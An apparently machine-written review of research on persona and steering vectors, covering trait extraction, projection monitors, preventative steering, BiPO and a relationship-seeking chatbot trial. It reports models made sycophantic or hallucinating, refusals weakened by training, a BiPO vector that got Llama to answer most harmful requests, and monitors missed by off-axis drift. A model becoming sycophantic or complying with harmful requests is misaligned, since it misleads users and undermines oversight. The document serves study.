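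6. The operator chooses a layer to steer.

The filter in step 4 is necessary because models don't always act as instructed. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applies the method to economic games, keeps a pair only if the positive reply scores at least 50 for the trait and the negative reply scores less. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a coherence score of at least 50.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested how much the vectors depend on the model used as the judge. When they replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each trait's vector kept almost the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.93). Human raters agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 91% of comparisons between two replies. However, GPT-4.1-mini had scored one reply in each pair below 20 and the other above 70, so the 91% figure is weak evidence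 of agreement on replies close to the cut-off.

For step 6, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered at several layers to find the one that increased the trait most. They estimate that an exhaustive search takes about 10 hours per trait on a graphics processor. *Persona Matters* avoids the search by using a layer halfway through the model.

### Which traits the vectors can change

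Chen and colleagues tested their vectors by adding them to the models' activations. The evil vector made a model talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent information. The model had no instructions to behave in these ways, so the vectors must have caused the changes.

Anthropic suggests the pipeline could in principle extract a vector for any trait someone can define. Zeng and colleagues tried it on 53 traits with Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if the model started below 70 and steering added at least 10. On Qwen3-8B, 16 of the 19 general personality and style traits were steerable, but on gpt-oss-20b only seven were. Empathy towards a patient was natural in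 both models, so steering added little.

gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples of evil responses, so the pipeline had nothing to contrast with the non-evil ones. Zeng and colleagues then extracted an evil vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and used it to steer the original successfully. The pipeline can therefore miss a direction that exists, because it needs the model to write examples of the trait.

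They also steered Qwen3-8B with every possible pair of the 19 general traits. Combining two steerable traits sometimes weakened both, but this never happened when one of the traits was natural. A shop that combines humour with optimism in its chatbot, for instance, would have to test the pair as well as each vector.

### Monitoring by projection

A persona vector can also measure a trait without changing the model. The measurement is the projection of an activation onto the vector, the same dot product that parameterised steering uses to find an activation's position.

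Suppose a sycophancy vector is (4, 3). Its length is 5, so the corresponding vector of length one is (0.8, 0.6). At the start of a conversation, the activation just before the chatbot's reply is (1, 2):

0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.0

Ten messages later it is (4, 3):

0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0

An operator who had set an alarm at a projection of 4 would now get a warning before the chatbot wrote a word. But if the activation had moved from (1, 2) to (−2, 6), a change as long as the vector itself, the projection would still be 2.0, because the monitor measures only movement along the vector.

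Chen and colleagues tested such monitors with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The projection before the reply predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait. This is a fairly easy test, because a prompt that asks for flattery puts the relevant information in the model's input. A shop with one fixed system prompt has a harder problem, because it wants to know which customers are about to receive flattery that nobody requested.

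### Steering after training and during training

Training can change a model's traits by accident. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on wrong answers to maths problems became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. They first tried to correct this by subtracting the relevant vector as the trained models generated text. This weakened the traits but also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

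Their alternative, preventative steering, which Anthropic compares to a vaccine, adds the unwanted vector during training and removes it afterwards. For example, the training data might normally push activations 3 units along the hallucination vector. If the software already adds those 3 units, changing the model's parameters to produce them would not reduce the training error. The finished model therefore lacks the shift when the software stops adding the vector.

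In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared the two methods on a task much like teaching a shop's chatbot a new catalogue. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cut-off, each phrased as 20 different conversations. Learning the facts made the model more likely to hallucinate. They then found the steering strength at which each method brought hallucination back to its original level.

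| Condition | Steering strength | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 6% |
| After training | None | 93% |
| Steering after training | 2.0 | 37% |
| Steering during training | 1.25 | 79% |

Subtracting the vector after training removed more than half of what the model had learned and lowered its MMLU accuracy. Steering during training lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points but did not reduce MMLU accuracy. Even this smaller loss could mean that a shop's chatbot gives wrong answers about one product in five, compared with one in fourteen without steering.

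Chen and Arditi also applied preventative steering to training data that did not encourage the unwanted traits. Scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU. The optimiser may have caused this by compensating for the steering. If the software adds 4 units and the data require none, the optimiser can shift the model 4 units the other way, and that shift remains after the steering ends. An operator could therefore end up with a model that differs from the original even when the data were harmless.

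The MMLU results don't rule out other side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the procedure on three models and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Training on hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals. Without steering, between 61% and 91% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark succeeded. At the highest preventative strength, 3, this fell to between 4% and 22%. The models still showed the hallucination trait at 70% to 95%, so the hallucination vector affected refusals more than it affected hallucination.

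For sycophancy on Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate on HarmBench began and ended at 48%, but compliance with unsafe prompts from XSTest, another safety benchmark, rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs, so they would not have revealed the changes in safety. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small differences are uncertain.

The weak effect on hallucination also differs from the result of the fact-learning experiment, where preventative steering removed the whole increase. Tang and colleagues used data designed to induce the trait and steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer. Either difference might explain the gap.

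### Screening training data

Operators can also use a persona vector to remove troublesome examples before training. For each example, they project the reply in the data and the reply the model would have written itself onto the vector, then subtract the second projection from the first. If the projections are 5.0 and 2.0, the difference is 3.0, and training on that example would pull the model towards the trait.

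Chen and colleagues tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They trained separate models on the examples with the highest differences, those with the lowest, and a random selection. Training on the highest group increased the trait most, and training on the lowest group usually reduced it relative to the random one. The pattern persisted after another language model removed every example that openly displayed the trait.

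Some of the flagged examples did not look suspicious. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay had high projections on the sycophancy vector, and replies that answered vague questions without asking for clarification promoted hallucination. For example, a shop's records might show an employee guessing which of four lamps a customer meant, and a person checking the transcript for false statements could easily approve it.

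Neither screening nor preventative steering adds computation when the finished chatbot runs. But both depend on the vector measuring the intended trait, and anything else it measures also affects which examples an operator discards.

### What else enters the vector

When a model writes freely under opposing instructions, the facts and advice can change along with the trait, whereas matched replies keep them the same. The patient assistant might explain the table legs in six steps, while the impatient one tells the customer to read the manual. The mean difference would then include length, detail and helpfulness as well as patience. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, sentence structure, answer format and task framing among the differences that commonly enter steering vectors.

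The persona vector can also reflect the instructions used to produce the replies. Each side of the contrast follows a different instruction, and attention can carry information about that instruction into the reply's activations. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this difference, because it is present in every pair. Using five wordings of each instruction reduces the influence of any particular phrase, but all the positive instructions still request the trait.

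A vector may also change more than its name suggests. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) built an anti-sycophancy vector for Llama-3-8B from the difference between replies that disagreed with the user and replies that agreed. Buchan then tested both sides of each topic, such as a user who says the Earth is flat and another who says it is round. Steering reduced agreement by 89% on questions of taste, where the unsteered model tended to agree with either side. But it also reduced agreement with correct factual statements by 14%, from a similar starting level. A test containing only false statements would have missed this second drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

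When matched replies are lettered answers, vectors built from them can follow the letters rather than their meanings. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then changed the meanings of the letters without changing the vectors. In one arrangement, steering moved the models' scores by 3.00 towards the letters that had originally been correct and by 0.33 away from the correct meanings. On another dataset of moral judgements, the vectors mostly followed meaning.

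The random lettering of the warmth set avoids the worst of this problem. Matched replies therefore give the cleaner contrast for a shop that wants to change only tone, even though they differ in length. The automated pipeline is more useful for traits such as sycophancy, where the content of the reply has to change.

### Several vectors for one trait

A vector that steers successfully need not be the direction the model normally uses for the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument for this. For a small push, a vector v changes the model's scores for the next token by approximately Jv. The matrix J records how each score responds to a small change in each number of the activation. Now take a vector v₀ that has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0:

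J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding any multiple of v₀ to the vector v leaves its effect unchanged. For example, if the scores depended only on the first number in a two-number vector, then (3, 0), (3, 5) and (3, −40) would all steer identically. No test of the model's output could show which one represented the trait.

The proof requires some directions to have no effect on the output. J can lack such directions, because the vocabulary has more entries than an activation has numbers. J also changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one question may have an effect on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite their measurement that Llama-3.1-8B's activations vary appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. That shows where the activations usually lie, but not which directions have no effect on the output, and they acknowledge that they have not verified the connection.

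Their main experiment is also less decisive than it looks. They added random vectors of length one, at right angles to the steering vector, and found little change in classifiers' scores for traits such as formality and politeness. If the steering vector is much longer than one, these added vectors are a small disturbance. In a second test, they made the added vector as long as the steering vector. On Qwen2.5-3B, the formality vector moved the output scores by a distance of 43.7, and the added vector moved them by another 40.9.

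Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the formality vector with a random one made a larger difference, 57.8. But this would happen even if the two vectors had nothing in common, because the replacement removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects are at right angles, the expected distance is √(43.7² + 40.9²) = 59.9, close to the measured value. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the original and altered vectors are equivalent.

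Better evidence comes from vectors that researchers built in different ways. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three evil vectors, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. Any two of them had a cosine similarity below 0.5, yet all three raised evil scores, by 10 to 13 points on average. The resulting texts showed different kinds of evil. For example, cruelty for pleasure became rare with the dialogue vector. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), vectors for whole roles such as sceptic and judge reduced sycophancy on two models, though they were nearly at right angles to a vector built specifically for sycophancy.

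Steering can therefore work along several directions, even if the mathematical result covers only an idealised case. This need not be a problem for an operator who only wants friendlier replies and has checked them. It is a bigger problem for monitoring, because a model could become more sycophantic along a different direction while its projection on the operator's vector stayed the same.

### Looking for a capitulation direction

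*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tested whether a model's activations reveal that it is about to abandon a correct answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answered trivia questions, then faced an objection such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When their first answer was correct, they switched to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time.

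For each question, the researchers compared the model's activations just before its second answer when it gave in with those when it held firm. They used AUROC to measure how well the mean difference separated the two groups. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the model gave in has a higher projection onto that difference than a randomly chosen case where it held firm. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Before the main test, they set 0.70 as the minimum for a usable vector.

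A pilot with 52 replies from Qwen gave an encouraging 0.81. But each activation contained 1,536 numbers, and with so few examples a mean difference can separate almost any two groups, even if someone has assigned the labels at random. When the researchers tested the vector on questions they had not used to build it, the score fell to 0.53. A larger sample gave these results:

| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
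|---|---|---|
| Questions used to build the vector | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| New questions | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Whether the user had objected, on new questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row is a control. The same method detected perfectly whether the user had objected, so it can find a strong direction, but it could barely predict whether the model would give in. The shop faces this second, harder monitoring problem. The weak result suggests that success with widely different system prompts may not carry over to conversations under one prompt.

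The result applies to two very small models and one position in the text. On the larger Llama-3-8B, Buchan could predict agreement on new topics from activations before the reply, with a score of 0.81, though that may be an easier task because some topics attract agreement more readily than others. Aamir and Bin Adil had decided in advance to run a steering experiment only if the vector passed, so they ran none, and their result doesn't establish that steering would fail. But it shows why anyone who builds a vector from a few dozen examples needs to test it on new questions.

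### Random vectors as controls

Steering disturbs the model's computation, and any disturbance of the same size might change a trait score. Researchers repeat the experiment with random vectors of equal length to separate this general effect from the effect of the vector's direction.

Kelkar and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred the answer that agreed with the user, on a logarithmic scale. On Gemma 2 27B, ten random vectors lowered this preference by only 0.15 on average, and all three critical roles had clearly larger effects. On Qwen 3 32B, random vectors lowered it by an average of 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the critical roles lowered it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more than that average. Much of the apparent success on Qwen could therefore come from simply disturbing the model.

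Moskvoretskii and colleagues used two controls on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints. One was a random vector. For the other, they shuffled the positive and negative labels on the replies and recomputed the mean difference, to test whether any vector built from the same texts would work. The real vectors' effects were three to ten times as large as those of the controls. For sycophancy, both controls usually lowered the score, while the real vector raised it by as much as 42.5 points. Together with the Qwen result, this suggests that a vector that reduces sycophancy needs a stricter comparison than one that increases it, since random disturbances can also reduce it.

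Neither control shows whether the vector encodes something other than the trait, such as reply length. Shuffling the labels removes any difference in length along with the difference in the trait, so a vector that encoded length would still outperform both controls if the judge model gave higher scores to longer replies. A shop testing a patience vector could add a third control, a vector built from long and short replies that are equally patient. If steering with that vector raised the patience score by a similar amount, length would be a plausible explanation for the original result.

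## A relationship-seeking vector tested against persona prompts

A mean difference is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of texts. Calculating it doesn't involve testing how adding the vector changes what the model writes, so researchers have to test that afterwards. Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) instead repeatedly adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the wanted replies more probable.

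*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a vector trained this way for conversations with more than 3,500 people. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, wanted to study how people respond to a chatbot that acts like a friend. They chose steering over a persona prompt because a trial needs finely graded doses of this behavior, and participants must not be able to talk the chatbot out of the dose they receive.

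### Relationship-seeking replies and their opposites

The target trait, relationship-seeking, is broader than warmth. It covers humour, displays of personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. The opposite trait, relationship-avoiding, means being formal and functional.

A furniture shop that only wants kinder wording from its chatbot would need a narrower vector than a relationship-seeking one, which might also make the chatbot claim experiences it never had. For example, if a customer says their new sofa has finally arrived, a warm reply is "That's great, I hope you enjoy it." A relationship-seeking reply might be "I'm so happy for you! I still remember my first evening on a new sofa."

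Three language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) wrote the training data. Each request contained a rubric for the two kinds of behaviour, a few examples and a scenario, such as a user looking for emotional support. The requests varied in whether they concerned the chatbot's style or its goals, and in whether they asked how it would respond in a given situation or showed it responding. The team gave each model 240 versions of the request, and the resulting 720 batches contained 5,510 distinct cases. A fourth model, o1-mini, rated the cases from 1 to 10 for correctness, relevance and realism, and the team kept the 89% that scored at least 7.

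This control is looser than the one Ogasawara and colleagues used for their warmth set. When rating relevance, o1-mini was instructed to look for confounds in general, but the criteria did not require both replies to agree with the user equally.

### Branched conversations

Each case supplied preference pairs, each with a prompt, a "chosen" reply that seeks a relationship and a "rejected" reply that avoids one. Many cases were conversations with several turns, where a chatbot's earlier replies influence its next one. If every friendly reply in the training data followed other friendly replies, training might produce a vector that only helps the model continue in a tone it had already adopted.

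Kirk and colleagues therefore branched the conversations. Suppose a user mentions starting a new job on Monday, gets a reply, and then admits to being nervous. The second pair of replies enters the dataset twice, once after a friendly first reply and once after a formal one. In the second version, the vector has to make a friendly reply more probable even though the chatbot has been formal so far. Branching produced 16,141 examples, 15,896 for training and 245 for testing. All the examples from one conversation went into the same set, so the test used only conversations that were not in the training set.

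It makes sense to train a vector on conversations if it will steer conversations, because vectors often transfer poorly to other kinds of text. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors built from prompts that asked for a particular style. The vectors' effects dropped significantly when the model had to summarise a text or write an email.

### The BiPO objective

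Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, developed BiPO after noticing a weakness in vectors built from lettered answers. In one training question, someone who finds buried gold must choose between keeping it secretly (A) and telling the authorities (B). They made Llama 2 7B Chat answer "A", added the usual wealth-seeking vector and let it continue. The model then wrote that it could not recommend keeping the gold, even though its activation at the letter "A" had been used as an example of wealth-seeking when building the vector.

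BiPO uses complete replies instead of letters. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model's parameters directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. BiPO leaves the parameters alone and trains only the vector v, by minimising

loss = −log σ(d × β × (T − O))

T is the change in the log-probability of the target reply when the software applies the vector:

T = log(probability with the vector / probability without it)

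O is the same quantity for the opposite reply. If the vector doubles the probability of the friendly reply and halves that of the formal one, T is log 2 = 0.69 and O is −0.69, so T − O is 1.39. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that value is close to 1. The loss therefore falls as the vector shifts probability from the formal reply to the friendly one.

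The software picks the direction d, either +1 or −1, at random for each batch of examples. It adds the vector when d is +1 and subtracts it when d is −1. Subtracting also flips the sign of T − O in the formula, so the loss falls if the formal reply becomes more probable. The same vector is trained for both directions. The table shows the loss averaged over the two directions for some invented vectors, with β at 0.1.

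| Effect of the vector | Loss when added | Loss when subtracted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Favours the friendly reply when added, no effect when subtracted | 0.626 | 0.693 | 0.660 |
| Favours the friendly reply when added and the formal one when subtracted | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.626 |
| Favours the friendly reply both times | 0.626 | 0.765 | 0.696 |

Under BiPO, a vector that has the same effect whether it is added or subtracted scores slightly worse than no vector at all. This matters because experiments with random vectors have shown that any large disturbance can change a trait score. The two-way training also let Kirk and colleagues use a single vector to produce both the cold and the friendly chatbots.

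The last symbol, β, controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. The losses in the table barely differ because the invented shifts are small. The log-probability of a real reply is a sum over all its tokens, so T − O can be much larger. With a low β such as 0.1, the loss keeps falling over a wider range of shifts before it levels off.

Training starts with a vector of zeros. The software draws a batch of pairs and a direction, computes the loss, changes the vector slightly to reduce that loss, and repeats. Cao and colleagues found that the resulting vectors steered Llama 2 7B Chat over a wider range than mean differences did. The difference was largest for harmful requests. The model answered 73% of them with a BiPO vector, but none without steering or with either of two mean-difference vectors.

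BiPO measures how much steering changes the probability of a reply relative to the original model. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) suspect that this limits BiPO when the desired reply is very unlike the model's normal output, such as a reply that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question. Their new objective uses the steered model's own log-probabilities instead, and it outperformed BiPO on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The weakness may matter less for friendliness, which is closer to a chatbot's normal output.

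### Choosing the model and layer

Kirk and colleagues trained vectors on two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tried seven layers between 5 and 23 in the smaller model and nine layers between 9 and 41 in the larger one. They trained each vector for 20 passes through the data and saved copies after 10, 15 and 20 passes to compare how well each steered the model.

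The selected vector was for layer 31 of the 70B model, which has 80 layers. The best of many candidates usually comes first partly by luck, so its score in the selection round is probably too high. BiPO trains the vector only at full strength, +1 or −1, so only a separate test can show whether half the vector produces half the effect.

### Ratings from 297 people

The team ran that test with 297 UK adults. Participants first read three prepared conversations in random order: one unsteered, one steered at a negative strength and one at a positive strength. They then chatted with a model steered at a strength drawn from seven values between −1.5 and 1.5. After each conversation, they rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on six scales, including cold to warm, robot-like to human-like and tool to friend. They used three more scales to rate whether the text was coherent, clear and grammatical. In a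 second task, they ranked replies to the same message at four strengths, then chatted with four differently steered models at once.

Human ratings of relationship-seeking rose almost linearly as the vector's strength increased. These ratings are stronger evidence than a judge model's score because a friendly manner is supposed to affect people. They also show that the intermediate strengths work, although training did not include them.

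Coherence showed no significant upward or downward trend, but a model that lost coherence equally at both ends would also show no overall trend. The team therefore also fitted a curve that could bend down at the ends and found little loss of coherence between −1 and 1. They had excluded ±1.5 from this analysis after seeing signs of degradation there. The later trials used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

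To compare these settings with ordinary chatbots, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, on a scale from 1 to 10, using 100 test prompts. The median 2025 model scored about the same as Llama steered at a strength of 0.28. A typical chatbot of that year therefore falls between the unsteered Llama, which was a little more reserved, and Llama steered at 0.5, which was somewhat friendlier.

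### The dose-response comparison with prompts

A system prompt can also ask for different degrees of a trait, such as "slightly friendly" or "extremely friendly". Kirk and colleagues compared how steadily the two methods raised the relationship-seeking score. The last column of the table assumes that the score rises in a straight line for each method.

| Method | Points per unit of strength | Rise from −1 to +1 |
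|---|---|---|
| Vector on Llama-3.1-70B | 2.39 | 4.8 |
| Prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.83 | 3.7 |
| Prompts on GPT-4o | 0.78 | 1.6 |

The vector had the steepest slope, but the size of a "unit" depends on the vector's length, so doubling the length would have roughly doubled the slope. Similarly, rewording the most extreme prompt would change the slope for prompts. A fairer measure is how wide a range each method covers while its replies stay coherent, and how evenly its steps divide that range. The vector does well on evenness, as the human ratings confirm. GPT-4o's shallow slope suggests that its prompted levels were hard to tell apart.

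The prompts and the vector also ran on different models, so the comparison changes both the method and the model. GPT-4o may respond weakly to requests for friendliness for reasons unrelated to prompting as a method. The most direct test would compare a prompt and a vector for the same persona on Llama-3.1-70B.

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, made this kind of comparison with smaller models and occupational roles. They built vectors for six roles, including a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law. Each vector was the average difference between a model's activations with the role prompt and with its default prompt, on the same questions. A judge model counted an answer as a success if it was coherent and fully in role.

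On Qwen2.5-7B, the vector alone raised the success rate by up to 22.8 percentage points over the unsteered model, which at best equalled the role prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, it added at most 7.0 points and finished about 20 points behind the prompt. The best results came from using both together at a low steering strength, which added 5.0 to 7.8 points to the prompt's success rate wherever the answers stayed coherent. (The combination did not slow the decline of the role over 30 turns of conversation.)

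These results don't contradict those of Kirk and colleagues, because the vectors were made differently. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues computed theirs from the effect of the prompt, so it would be surprising if they regularly beat the prompt itself. Vectors trained by an optimiser on thousands of replies don't have this limit. But Wu and colleagues also trained their vectors, and still found that prompting was better at inserting a concept, such as words related to apple trees, into an answer. Studies of Big Five personality traits also disagree about which method works better.

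The result may also depend on the age of the prompted models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o have both long been superseded, and prompts can become more effective when a developer updates a model. Kurzeja and a co-author saw this happen at Google DeepMind. Their vectors, trained with a method similar to BiPO, raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% on the first version of Gemini 1.5. On the second version, prompting had improved so much that the vectors no longer beat it, and the project ended. TruthfulQA measures accuracy, not friendliness, but the 2.39 against 1.83 result could also reverse with a newer model.

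### When users ask for another style

The methods differed much more when users asked the chatbot to change its manner. The relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points with the vector and by 3.9 to 4.5 points with prompts, close to half of a ten-point scale.

The mechanism makes this plausible. With a persona prompt, the model has to weigh the prompt against what the user writes. With steering, the software keeps adding the vector whatever the user writes. A request for a more formal tone may change what the model computes, but the software still pushes the next token towards friendliness.

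Wu and colleagues found a similar advantage for trained vectors over prompts. They used each method to stop the same Gemma models from mentioning a concept, then tried to break the restriction with adversarial messages. The messages often defeated the prompts, but the vectors kept working.

However, Kirk and colleagues ran their override test at strengths of −1.5 and 1.5, outside the range they used in the trials. Steering at ±1 is two thirds as strong, and at ±0.5 one third, so a user's request could have considerably more effect at those settings. The team had also seen signs of degradation at ±1.5. A model that had become worse at following instructions in general would score well on this test, because it would also ignore requests about style. One could check for this by asking the steered model for something unrelated to friendliness, such as an answer in two sentences.

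It is also debatable whether the prompted models failed. Developers train chatbots to treat much of a persona prompt as a default that users can adjust, and users who ask for a more businesslike tone normally want the chatbot to comply. But in an experiment, if participants in the coldest group could ask for a friendlier chatbot, the groups would become more alike and the trial would underestimate the effect of the dose.

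A shop, by contrast, wants customers to be able to change its chatbot's tone. A customer returning a cot after a miscarriage may ask the chatbot to stop being cheerful, and a chatbot that can't comply is worse than one with an unstable persona. The shop could have its software recognise such requests and lower the steering strength, but the persona would then depend on how reliably the software recognises them. An operator can specify in a prompt which parts of a persona are fixed and which are adjustable, but with a vector, additional software has to make that distinction.

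### Twelve benchmarks and a rise in sycophancy

Kirk and colleagues also ran the steered model through 12 benchmarks, because coherent text can still be wrong or sycophantic. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the coldest steering setting to 88.6% at the friendliest.

A test of general knowledge might have missed this. Cao and colleagues measured the effect of four BiPO vectors, including ones for power-seeking and wealth-seeking, on accuracy across 1,710 MMLU questions, and none changed it by more than half a percentage point.

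The 51.7-point rise in sycophancy covers the whole range of vector strengths, and no operator would move a chatbot from one end to the other. If sycophancy rose evenly across that range, making the model friendlier than its default would add about 26 points, and making it colder would remove about as many. An operator would need the figure for the strength it planned to use.

The warmth vector of Ogasawara and colleagues, by contrast, left sycophancy almost unchanged, possibly because their replies held agreement constant. But the vector had little effect on warmth either, so it may have been too weak to have side effects.

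Another possibility is that friendliness and agreement are connected inside the model, in which case better training data would have a limited effect. *The Geometry of Yes* reports that steering Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B towards positive emotions made both more sycophantic. The experiments did not support one obvious explanation, that positive emotion overlaps with directions for seeking approval and complying with requests.

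The sycophancy result makes the trials harder to interpret. Participants who talked to a friendlier chatbot were probably also talking to one that agreed with them more. If they became more attached to it, the cause could be the friendliness, the agreement, or both. Separating the two would require another group of participants, whose chatbot was equally friendly but no more sycophantic than the original model.

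## Big Five steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each is a scale. Someone low in extraversion is reserved, and someone low in neuroticism stays calm under pressure. Psychologists have spent decades refining questionnaires for the Big Five, which makes these traits convenient for comparing trait vectors with persona prompts and fine-tuning. The comparisons conflict, and two that share authors and much of their method have opposite results.

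### Vectors and prompts in 14 models

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, compared steering vectors with prompts on 14 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families. For each trait, they had Llama 3.1 8B write short statements in the voice of someone with the trait or its opposite, and kept 500 of each. One statement for agreeableness is "I like to see the best in others." They collected activations for each statement in two ways. In the full-statement version, the user says "Tell me about yourself" and the model replies with the statement. In the yes/no version, the user asks whether the statement describes the model, and the model replies "Yes" or "No".

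They computed six kinds of vector from these activations. Two were mean differences, one for each version. The other four came from linear classifiers trained to separate the two groups in the yes/no version.

They also measured steering strength in a unit that means the same thing at every layer, by halving the mean difference:

v = (average with the trait − average with its opposite)/2

Suppose the extraverted statements average 8 along this direction and the introverted ones average 2. The midpoint is 5 and the vector has length 3, so a strength of 1 moves activations by the distance from the midpoint to the extraverted average. At another layer the averages might be 800 and 200. A strength of 1 would then move activations by 300, which is again the distance from the midpoint to the extraverted average.

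At each layer, the software raised the steering strength one unit at a time and measured the replies' fluency with a small classifier trained to recognise acceptable sentences. The search ended when average fluency fell below 95% of its unsteered level, when more than 5% of replies fell below 90% of that level, or when the model repeated its answers word for word for three steps. A second small classifier scored the trait during this long search. It was trained on the same statements as the vectors and gave higher scores to replies that sounded like those statements, so GPT-5.1 scored the final comparison.

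The test consisted of open-ended situations, such as what the model would do on seeing children throw rocks at a tied-up dog. Each reply began with "I would" and ran to at most 64 more tokens. The competing method was Personality Prompting, which describes a person with the trait in a paragraph of the system prompt. The judge rated each trait from 1 to 5, and the team combined the ratings into one number per method:

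steerability = average over the five traits of (rating when steered up + 6 − rating when steered down)

The maximum is 10. A model that doesn't respond to steering at all scores 6, because its two ratings are equal and cancel out.

| Model | Vector | Personality Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 8.5 | 7.3 |
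| Gemma 3 12B | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.5 | 9.0 |

The full-statement mean-difference vector scored higher than the prompt in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. These percentages understate the gap because every score includes 6 points that a model would get even if the method had no effect. On OLMo 3.1 32B, the prompt moved the score by 1.3 points and the vector moved it by 2.5, almost twice as far. On Llama 3.2 3B, where the vector's advantage was smallest, the prompt moved the score by 2.3 points and the vector by 2.6.

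All three exceptions were Gemma models. The prompt did better on the 4B and 27B versions, and on the 1B version the search found only one setting that worked. The authors could not explain this failure.

A hybrid of the prompt and the vector scored higher than either method alone in 13 of the 14 models. It improved on the prompt by 5.6% to 21.9% and on the vector by 3.3% to 26.7%. On Gemma 3 27B, these percentages imply a hybrid score of 9.5, so adding even a much weaker vector improved on the prompt alone. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues had similar success combining prompts and vectors for occupational roles.

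Blas and colleagues gave the vector an advantage by searching many layers and strengths for the best one while using only one form of prompt. Their paper's main text also describes no questions held back for the final test. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how much such a search inflates results. They chose strengths for mean-difference vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination on ten questions, then tested them on ten others. For all three models, the average trait scores on the new questions were within two points of the best scores on the full set. But with their own trained steering method, only six of the nine combinations of trait and model stayed above the required coherence on the new questions. The trait scores of Blas and colleagues are therefore probably sound, but an operator should recheck fluency on its own customers' questions.

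### An earlier result in favour of prompting

Blas and Ferrara also co-wrote the study that their paper contradicts, *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025). The study compared prompts, vectors and fine-tuning on both emotions and the Big Five, and concluded that prompting was the most effective method overall. Its most detailed figures are for emotions. The table shows how often a judge model recognised the intended emotion in open-ended replies from Llama 3.1 8B, along with a fluency rating out of 5.

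| Method | Emotion recognised | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with five example statements | 87.3% | 4.6 |
| Vector at layers 16 and 17 | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Vector at all layers, high strength | 92.4% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuning on emotional text | 73.5% | 4.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 57.8% | 4.5 |

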